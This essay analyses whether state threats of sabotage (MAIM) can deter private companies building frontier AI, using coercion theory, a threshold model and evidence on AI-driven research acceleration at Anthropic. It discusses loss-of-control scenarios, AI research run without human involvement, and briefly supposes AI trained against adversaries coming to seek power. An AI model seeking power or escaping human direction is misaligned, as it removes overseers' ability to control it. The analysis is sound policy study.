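# Whether threats of sabotage between states can govern frontier AI built by private companies

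## Sabotage deterrence and the companies that build frontier AI

Sabotage deterrence means discouraging another state from pursuing a dangerous AI project by threatening to disable it. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed it as a way for great powers to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, defined there as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

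Under MAIM, governments threaten each other with sabotage, but frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, comes almost entirely from companies. If Beijing warns Washington about a San Francisco firm's project, the warning prevents anything only if Washington can and will stop the firm, or if the firm is frightened enough to stop on its own. Whether either would happen is the main open question about the proposal, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, says little about it.

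### Why a rival would want to stop the project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to stop the project, whether or not the rival will be able to control what it builds. If the rival loses control, the system endangers every state, including the one watching. If the rival keeps control, it could have the other state at its mercy. A government that thinks runaway AI is a fantasy therefore still has to worry about a rival with overwhelmingly better AI. Even if it trusts the rival's intentions, it has to worry that engineering mistakes will cause the rival to lose control.

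If a state keeps control of its AI, the danger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead in AI large enough to let that state dominate all the others. A smaller lead might win conventional fights but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A monopoly would have to defeat nuclear deterrence too, for instance with sensors that find hidden submarines or a missile shield that works. That would be hard. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack on an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Still, a rival only has to believe in the danger to consider sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear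 programme in the early 1960s, before China had much of an arsenal to fear.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, where AI systems build their successors. In their illustration, a developer starts with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies would, in theory, give the developer the labour of a million researchers. Their argument requires far less than a millionfold gain, because a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

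A recursion is the quickest route to a monopoly, but Hendrycks and colleagues call a loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs one at full speed with present safeguards. They think a racing state that fears defeat might accept a chance of losing control above one in ten. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, when some of his colleagues feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

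A recursion is therefore the proposal's main redline, meaning a stated or understood limit whose crossing would bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the clear case of a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state designing the next generation with no human involvement. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many rival definitions) would deter nobody, but they argue that a redline need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Delaney takes the vagueness more seriously. He notes that research is automated by degrees, so a developer could advance in steps too small to provoke anyone. He also acknowledges that a rival can start with mild sabotage to show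 where its limit lies.

### The ladder, and the claim that it already stands

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any act that disrupts a rival's AI project, and they rank the options by severity. Espionage is the least severe. Covert sabotage is next, and it degrades a project while hiding the interference, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's uranium enrichment. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply follow, then physical strikes on the same targets. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI, are the most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

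*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could not protect its project by spending more. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal insiders. The paper concludes from the ease of attack and the difficulty of defence that MAIM "Is the Default Regime", as one of its headings puts it. Even without a treaty, a state that seeks a monopoly should expect a rival to sabotage the attempt.

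It is unclear how literally to take "default", because the paper's wording shifts. According to the abstract, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. According to the executive summary, the world is approaching it, and an answer to a frequent question near the end describes it as something that "may soon exist". The most charitable reading is that the vulnerability already exists but states do not yet share an understanding of it. Hendrycks and colleagues make that understanding the one condition, writing that states must "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

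There is little sign that states have accepted a regime in which each side's AI projects are open to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says the United States has no national AI deterrence strategy and calls this a "significant gap in U.S. strategy". It recommends deterring attacks on American AI with sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which is hard to reconcile with accepting that American projects are open to attack. Delaney adds that cyberattacks between rivals are routine, while missile strikes on another power's civilian AI projects lie far outside present norms. The word "default" is therefore fair for cyberattacks, but it is a forecast when applied to missile strikes.

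### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The likeness is loose, because a state carries out its threat under MAD in retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to head off Iran's nuclear programme.

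Two of the usual requirements of nuclear deterrence then no longer apply. The threatening state doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, because it isn't waiting to be struck first. The target also doesn't need to know who struck, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening harm beyond the failure. A good lock deters a burglar by denial, and the threat of prison deters him by punishment. MAD is pure punishment. MAIM is mostly denial, since the racing state loses the project and the money invested in it, and it becomes punishment only near the top of the escalation ladder. Critics dispute whether losing the project is enough to deter a determined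 state; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several of them in its notes.

MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours mutual deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides down, while a race speeds both up. But it warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable. As a precedent for avoiding this, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They want similar understandings against fortifying data centres, along with inspections and agreed escalation ladders. They hope the standoff would last only until states can supervise a slow recursion together.

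The governments that signed the 1972 arms control agreements owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but data centres belong to companies, which have ordinary commercial reasons to keep spies and saboteurs out. Deterrence by sabotage only works if the data centres stay vulnerable, so somebody would have to persuade the companies to leave them that way.

### Who builds and pays for frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI develop the leading American models. Some own their data centres and others rent from the large cloud companies, so data-centre spending is clearest in the accounts of four firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what these four tell investors about capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

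| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Together | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Most of this spending goes on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Some of it is not for AI, and very little pays for any single frontier model. According to the Finance.ua summary, SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

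Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP. The four companies' spending plans equal more than 2 percent of a roughly $31 trillion economy, though some of the building is abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that a cost of several hundred billion dollars would discourage states from burying their data centres, but the four companies now spend more than that in a year. Cost therefore looks like less of an obstacle now, though burying data centres would still add years of delay.

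Private investors pay for frontier AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $9.1 billion more cash than it generated, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). It issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of stock that quarter. Google, Meta and Amazon together generated $36.4 billion of free cash flow in the same quarter of 2025. A year later, their combined free cash flow was negative $45.2 billion, according to figures relayed by Finance.ua.

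Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on other firms' computers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives its revenue as $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $41 million in all of 2023, and its long-term purchase commitments and leases as $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. It attributes a loss of about $80 billion in the accounts to revaluing notes as the company's value rose, and reports that cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, and some are also shareholders or soon will be. An attack on Anthropic's project could therefore easily damage Amazon's property.

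States build very little frontier AI themselves. The most ambitious American government effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that the order likens the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order's substance is more modest. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research using federal data and the national laboratories' computers. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in 2024, but the government has not announced one. In China, too, the best-known models come from firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Secret state programmes may exist, but no state-run project is publicly known to compete with the companies at the frontier.

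### An argument about states

Hendrycks and colleagues observe in their introduction that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way, financed by many of the world's most powerful corporations. But the corporations mostly disappear once the chapter on deterrence begins. From there on, the paper describes a rival state racing toward a monopoly and a state that can expect a rival to disable its project. Companies reappear as targets for foreign spies, holders of secrets that need better protection, and objects of regulation.

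They recommend light regulation. They set out low, medium and high levels of government control and choose the medium one throughout, which for domestic AI means mandatory testing and clearer liability. They reject nationalisation, and they are wary of licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They also oppose a government-run superintelligence project, which they expect rivals to attack. Each position is defensible, but together they leave a government with few ways to stop the activity that would lead rivals to threaten it. A government can withdraw a licence before a dangerous project starts, whereas liability mostly takes effect after the harm, which in this case is the loss of control over a superintelligence.

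Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, the proposal's main redline, and they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. Mowshowitz likewise reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company's core business plan is to close the loop of AI improving AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. That isn't yet a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since people still direct the research.

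Hendrycks and Khoja use the companies' plans as evidence of what "a nation that unlocked recursive AI development" might do, but they don't argue that a company's plans are evidence of what a nation would do. A company can start recursive AI development without its government deciding to, and perhaps without its government knowing.

Delaney is the rare writer on the subject who says openly that he is simplifying here. He had earlier argued, with Peter Wildeford, that mutual sabotage of AI would probably not work, and he later rebuilt the case for MAIM as three premises. For simplicity he takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks the logic holds for any pair of rivals:

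1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will carry out maiming attacks, which he defines as attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives these about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold, which multiply to about 25 percent. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance that China attacks and causes the six-month delay. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is the chance that this happens and the United States carries on despite the damage.

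Delaney treats each country as one actor making coherent decisions. He thinks this is somewhat accurate for China, but acknowledges that many independent private companies make key decisions about AI in the United States. He keeps the simplification because the US government would probably take a more active role once China began to attack, which makes the assumption reasonable "in some cases".

That is a sensible guess about what happens after the first attacks, but it is less relevant to deterrence, which is supposed to work before them, while the companies are still making the key decisions. It also leaves a step out of the third premise. For the United States to back down, the government has to want to, and then the companies have to stop. Delaney's stated reasons for his 60 percent are that China could do real damage and that Americans would badly want to avoid a major war. Both concern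 whether the government would want to yield, not whether it could make the companies comply. If there were a 50 percent chance that the companies would stop, his 25 percent would drop to about 13; if the chance were 80 percent, it would drop to 20. Nobody has estimated the actual chance, which depends on whether rival states would hold a government responsible for what its companies build, whether that government could restrain the companies in law and in practice, and fast enough to matter, and what the companies would do once they knew that a foreign power might wreck their data centres.

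## How a threat against a state could stop a company

A foreign threat of sabotage can influence a company directly, by frightening it, or indirectly, through its home state (the state whose law governs it). The indirect route can work even if the company cares very little about the foreign threat, as long as it cares what its own government will do to it.

The direct route fails if the company thinks the potential gain is worth the risk. The indirect route fails if the home government would rather take the risk than stop the company, or wants to stop it but can't. States have often used the indirect route against armed groups, and their record is the closest thing we have to evidence about when it works.

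### Threats against states that shelter armed groups

In triadic coercion, a state threatens or strikes a second state to make that state act against a non-state actor on its territory. In *Triadic Coercion*, the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili (2018) traced Israel's use of the strategy over seventy years. Israel has used it against all of its neighbours, usually over attacks by Palestinian groups or by Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement.

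Pearlman and Atzili found that triadic coercion works better against a strong host than a weak one, although states normally prefer to coerce weak opponents. A weak host can't do what the coercer demands, however hard it is hit. In an interview about the book, they said the host needs the competence to act against the group and a leadership cohesive enough to do so even when the policy is unpopular.

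Egypt is a clear case. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed into Israel from the Gaza Strip, which Egypt controlled, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. Neither King Farouk nor the officers who overthrew him wanted the raids, but they lacked the authority in Gaza to stop them. After the Suez War of 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser led a much stronger regime, and Egypt effectively sealed the border for the next decade. The war had also shown Nasser that he would lose another one, which gave him a better reason to stop the raids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger regime.

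Syria was a similar case. According to Atzili's *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, Israeli retaliation there achieved nothing in the 1960s, but threats worked in the 1970s against the stable regime of Hafez al-Assad.

Lebanon is a lasting example of threats against a state failing to stop a group inside it. During the 2006 war, Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting the country's electricity and fuel in stages until Beirut took responsibility for Hezbollah. A minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this was "not my business". Pearlman and Atzili attribute such choices to strategic culture, meaning beliefs and habits that make force seem the right response whether or not it works. If they are right, a rival might threaten a government even when that government has no means of controlling its AI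 companies.

The policy website South Asian Voices applied the theory to two Indian cases. Bhutan tolerated Indian insurgents on its soil through the 1990s. India pressed Bhutan through diplomacy, helped train its army and took care not to undermine its king, and in December 2003 Bhutan drove the insurgents out in its first military operation in 140 years. Pakistan's dictator Zia-ul-Haq was defiant but had firm control of the country. After India ran a covert campaign inside Pakistan, the two countries' intelligence chiefs agreed to call off their operations. Indian pressure failed in 2001 and 2008, when parts of the Pakistani state kept helping militants the government had banned.

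These cases fit the theory, but a regime's strength is easier to judge after the event than before it. Pakistan too had a military ruler in 2001, yet it counts as weak under the theory. Anyone making a forecast about an AI power would have to define strength in advance.

Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, argues that coercion through a third party depends on the third party's leverage over the real target. The third party doesn't have to control the territory where the target sits. Israel failed in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah. But in 1938 Nazi Germany manoeuvred Britain and France into pressing their ally Czechoslovakia to accept German demands, and in 1973 the Soviet Union forced the United States to restrain Israel.

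### From armed groups to AI companies

None of this research is about AI companies. Applying it to them is an inference, and the likeness fails in several places.

In one respect a company is easier for its government to control than a militia is. It has a registered address, bank accounts and employees who expect to obey the law. If it defies its government it can litigate, lobby or try to move abroad, but it can't fight the army.

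But the home state usually wants the company to succeed. Egypt's rulers in the early 1950s had little to lose by stopping the raids, whereas a government that stopped its world-leading AI companies at a rival's demand would give up tax revenue, military advantage and influence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis suggests that governments may let private firms push ahead because they fear that any intervention would spoil their chance of winning.

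Israel was far stronger than Lebanon, and India than Bhutan, but neither China nor the United States has that kind of superiority over the other. Atzili told the interviewer Stacie Goddard in 2024 that triadic coercion has four conditions: the coercer must be stronger than the host, at least in the immediate theatre; it must show that it is resolved to act; it must state its redlines clearly; and the host must have strong institutions and a politically secure regime. The 1973 case is a better guide, because one nuclear superpower did push another into restraining somebody else. But Washington was restraining a foreign ally, which is politically very different from restraining one of its largest industries at home.

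The demand is also harder to define than a demand to stop border raids, which either happen or don't. An AI company does lawful research, most of it no threat to anyone, and the rival objects to what that research may lead to. A government that wanted to comply might not know how much of the research it had to stop.

Whether the United States would count as a strong host is uncertain. It has capable institutions, but Atzili's condition also requires leaders who can put national security ahead of domestic politics. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, describes a powerful private AI sector over which the US government has "only limited influence". He describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled, and thinks Chinese leaders might doubt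 that Washington could control an AGI built by an American lab.

Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterring an AI project. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the redline. The deterring state must be able to monitor the redline and communicate it, and must have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh the gains, and the deterred party must respond to costs and benefits. MIRI's essay assumes throughout that the deterred party is a government. If a company runs the project, the last two conditions must hold for both the government and the company, and Atzili's condition of a strong host must also be met.

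### A model with two thresholds

A small model with invented numbers illustrates where the indirect route fails. Nobody has measured the real numbers. Let p be the chance that the rival will sabotage the project if it goes ahead, and suppose for simplicity that the company and its government agree on p.

The company gains G if the project survives and loses L if sabotage destroys it. Others, such as insurers or the state, may cover a share i of the loss. A company that presses on also faces an expected domestic penalty c, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Stopping counts as zero. Pressing on is then worth (1 − p)G − p(1 − i)L − c, and the company stops when that is negative:

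p > (G − c) / (G + (1 − i)L)

The home state gains a national benefit B if the project survives and suffers harm H if the rival attacks. Restraining the company costs it K, which includes lost growth, political trouble and the danger of falling behind. Letting the project run is worth (1 − p)B − pH, and restraint is worth −K. The state restrains the company when:

p > (B + K) / (B + H)

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, describes a specific case of this choice, in which the United States chooses between conceding some AI development and risking war with China.

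In this example, G = 100, L = 50, B = 100, K = 30, H = 300 and p = 0.4. With no penalty and no one covering its losses, the company stops only if the chance of sabotage exceeds 0.67. At 0.4, it expects to gain 40 by continuing, so the threat does not stop it directly. If others cover 80 percent of its loss, the threshold rises to 0.91.

The state has more to fear than the company, because it would lose three times as much in an attack as it could gain from the project. It stops the project once the probability of an attack passes 0.325. At 0.4, it expects to lose 60 by letting the project run and only 30 by stopping it. If the state can make the company expect a penalty of 60 for continuing, the company's threshold falls to 0.27, so the company also stops at 0.4. The same penalty would narrowly stop even a company with 80 percent cover, which expects to make 56 by continuing, before the penalty.

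| Case, with a 0.4 chance of sabotage | State's threshold | State acts? | Company's threshold | Company stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone, no cover | n/a | n/a | 0.67 | No |
| Company alone, 80 percent cover | n/a | n/a | 0.91 | No |
| Restraint costs 30, expected penalty 60 | 0.325 | Yes | 0.27 | Yes |
| Restraint costs 90, so no penalty | 0.475 | No | 0.67 | No |
| Restraint costs 30, expected penalty 30 | 0.325 | Yes | 0.47 | No |

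If the government would lose 90 by restraining the company, the threat fails to stop the project. The government expects to lose only 60 by letting the project run, so it leaves the company alone. Even a government that fully believes the threat could make this choice, though an outsider might see it as recklessness or disbelief.

If the expected penalty is only 30, the company continues the project even though its government has yielded to the rival and ordered it to stop. This can happen even when the law isn't lenient, because a fine of 120 amounts to an expected penalty of 30 if the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying it.

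For coercion to work, a government also has to believe it will be safe if it yields, which the arithmetic leaves out. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, notes that promises, like threats, can lack credibility, and cites Reid Pauly's work on the "assurance dilemma". Suppose the state in the example thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the rival will attack even after the state restrains its company, perhaps because the rival doesn't believe the company has stopped. The state's threshold then rises from 0.325 to about 0.44, so a 0.4 chance of sabotage is no longer enough to make it yield.

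A government could also try to deter a rival's sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Mueller doubts that a threat against the rival's own AI sector would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might happily sacrifice its weaker AI sector to destroy the leader's stronger one. A broader threat would frighten the rival more, but carrying it out could start a larger war, so the rival might not believe it.

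The model also assumes that everyone weighs only the average outcome, not the risk. Abecassis points out that cautious leaders might abandon a project when sabotage seems likely, even if the average outcome favours continuing. He adds that fear of a rival's victory could make them bolder than usual. Either attitude would shift the thresholds, but the state would still have to prefer restraint first, and that preference would then have to affect the company.

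### Whether sabotage costs more than stopping

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat gives a state any reason to stop. They argue that the loss from halting a project voluntarily is "essentially the same" as the loss from a maiming attack, because the programme ends either way. If so, the state might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

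In the model, their claim means that an attack does the state exactly as much harm as restraint. The state's threshold is then exactly 1, so it will not yield unless sabotage is certain. The objection is therefore right if its premise is right. The chain held in the worked example only because an attack did ten times as much harm as restraint. Covert sabotage of one project would hardly do that much harm to a large country. A harm of 300, as in the example, has to include things like open attacks on infrastructure and a serious danger of war.

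The premise is less accurate for a company. A company that stops a dangerous project keeps its data centre and can use it for ordinary products, whereas sabotage may destroy the building. But the more of that loss others cover, the smaller the difference between the two outcomes. If others cover all of it and the company faces no domestic penalty, its threshold is also 1.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a rival's project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped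 them. He admits that this is a small sample. He concludes that delay would not deter a state that sees world dominance within reach, so the threat would have to include broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Suppose instead that sabotage only delays the project, so the company and the state each keep half of their gains. The company's own threshold is then 1, and even a penalty of 60 leaves it exactly undecided at a 0.4 chance of sabotage. The state's threshold rises only from 0.325 to 0.37, so it still acts. The direct route therefore fails, while the indirect one is weaker but still works because the state mainly fears the wider harm. This agrees with Abecassis that the deterrence comes from punishment.

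A delay matters more when the race is close. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also cite Wildeford and Delaney's estimate that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. A one-year delay that affected only the leading side could erase its whole lead. If each side delayed the other equally, as in the tabletop exercises, the lead would stay the same and neither would have much reason to stop.

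The more harm an attack would do, the less likely a rival is to carry it out against a nuclear power. Suppose covert sabotage has a 0.8 chance of happening but would do the state only 50 units of harm. With the other numbers unchanged, the state carries on because 0.8 is below its threshold of 0.87. If open attacks would do 300 units of harm but have only a 0.2 chance of happening, the threshold falls to 0.325 and the state still carries on. A proposal that combines likely but mild sabotage with the threat of severe but unlikely escalation could therefore fail to deter at either level. Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder is meant to connect the two, so that a state that carries on after mild sabotage comes to expect something worse.

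Hendrycks and Khoja answer the equal-cost objection by arguing that threats can be useful even if a state pursues superintelligence regardless. A rival can push the state towards safer methods by reserving its most severe threats for the riskiest ones, above all an intelligence recursion (AI research without human involvement). The state will also have to divert money from research to protecting its project. If it fortifies the project while refusing to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and others can then justify "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would persist if it expected such a response.

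The reply's best point is about steering, because a state loses less by giving up one method than by giving up AI. Suppose a recursion would bring the state only 40 units more than slower research, and the state would lose only 10 by forbidding it. If covert sabotage would do 50 units of harm, the state does better to forbid the recursion whenever the chance of sabotage is above 0.56. A 0.8 chance is therefore enough to stop the recursion, although the same threat was not enough to stop the whole programme.

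However, Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a recursion is the most plausible path to AI dominance. If they are right, they want states to give up the most valuable part, and 40 is far too low. The steering argument works best on a government that thinks slower research would get it nearly everything it wants, or that fears losing control of a recursion. Such a government expects little net benefit from a recursion, so a modest threat could persuade it to forgo one.

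The argument about the cost of protection is weaker for a company. Suppose protection costs the company 20 and reduces the chance of sabotage from 0.4 to 0.2. The company then expects to make 50 by continuing, compared with 40 before. The threat has slowed it a little, because it has less money for research, but it now has more reason to continue. A fortified data centre is also weak evidence of a government's intentions if a company built it, since companies also have to keep out thieves and commercial spies.

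Two of the three RAND writers have since suggested other ways to keep the peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to absorb an attack without losing much progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In the model, resilience lowers both the chance that sabotage succeeds and the harm it does. It may well prevent attacks, but it also removes the pressure on a government to restrain its companies, which should worry anyone who wants the threat of sabotage to slow AI down.

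### Slowing both sides

Deterrence may look better when it applies to both rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides and removes the incentive to race, because neither state can expect to get far ahead before the other disables its project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If neither state races, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs understate the dangers and exaggerate the prize, so in their revised version a lone racer gets 3 and two racers get 1 each. They warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

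They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, but a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races, and it loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Fear that the other side will race is therefore enough to keep the race going. Mutual deterrence could reduce that fear as well as the prize, because a state that held back could still sabotage a rival that raced, and so would no longer have to race to avoid domination.

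In the two-threshold model, that relief reduces what a government loses by holding back. Suppose it loses 90 if its rival keeps racing, mostly because it would fall behind, and only 30 if the rival holds back too. Its threshold is then 0.475 in a race and 0.325 in a mutual slowdown, so a 0.4 chance of sabotage is enough only in the slowdown. Because each government's restraint makes it easier for the other to hold back, one government's failure to control its companies could undo the other's success. If American companies carried on despite Washington's orders, Beijing's loss from holding back would return to 90, and it would have good reason to let its own companies race too.

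Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect a slowdown to last indefinitely. Better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the computing power that a given AI system needs, and developers may learn to spread training across many sites, so at some point they will no longer need the huge data centres that make good targets. Until then, a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But the standoff might also do harm, since states that expect to confront each other could train their AI systems to prevail over adversaries, which might encourage the systems to seek power. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether the benefit or the harm would be larger.

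Companies have reasons to race that an understanding between governments doesn't remove. Anthropic, for instance, competes mainly with other American companies. If the US and Chinese governments both decided to slow down, the commercial reward for winning would remain, and the company in the example would still stop voluntarily only if the chance of sabotage reached 0.67. Mutual deterrence gives each government a better reason to restrain its companies, but each would still have to impose a penalty large enough to make them comply.

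## What a rival state can learn about a company's project

The chance of sabotage, treated so far as a single number, depends on whether the rival notices a dangerous project and can tell it apart from ordinary business. The threat gives a company little reason to hold back if it expects the rival to overlook its project, and none if it expects an attack whatever it does.

A rival state will struggle to tell what AI companies are doing, partly because several are working towards the same goal at once. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also train new models, so the size of a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose. The step a rival most fears, AI taking over AI research, is a change in how a company works and may not require a new building.

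### What shows from outside

Large data centres are easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to expose undeclared ones, and Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that their power supplies are also visible. Wildeford and Delaney warn that development could become harder to detect if developers learn to train models across many sites or build underground. They add that even if development stays visible, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting AI is.

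Daley recalls a similar problem in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections. Moscow offered three a year, Washington wanted seven, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A large training run and a surge in customer use could be just as hard to tell apart, since both keep many chips busy.

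Chip purchases are also an unreliable guide to progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek built R1 with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track talent and energy as well, but a company that was automating its research might hire fewer researchers, so a rival wouldn't know whether to worry more about a hiring spree or a hiring freeze.

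A rival that studies a company's new releases learns what the company could do some time ago. The best evidence of this lag is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could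 still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. A rival that tracked Anthropic's buildings and chips would therefore probably have missed the change. Someone with only public information could just as easily have suspected that Anthropic had trained one unusually large model. Even specialists underestimated the speed-up; Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

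### The observability objection

Arnold argues that sabotage deterrence could fail because a rival's progress is hard to judge. Data centres and chips are poor measures of progress when a new algorithm or model design can matter as much. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and leaders can respond. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some of them across many sites, which is a lot for any intelligence service to watch. Spying is also dangerous, because an agency that steals files to learn about a rival's progress can use them to catch up. Arnold adds that a state fearing sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

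He thinks the task is easier for China, since American labs have lax security and work in an open society. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate, although the leading ones increasingly publish their models. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that intelligence agencies could read most AI companies' internal messages without much difficulty.

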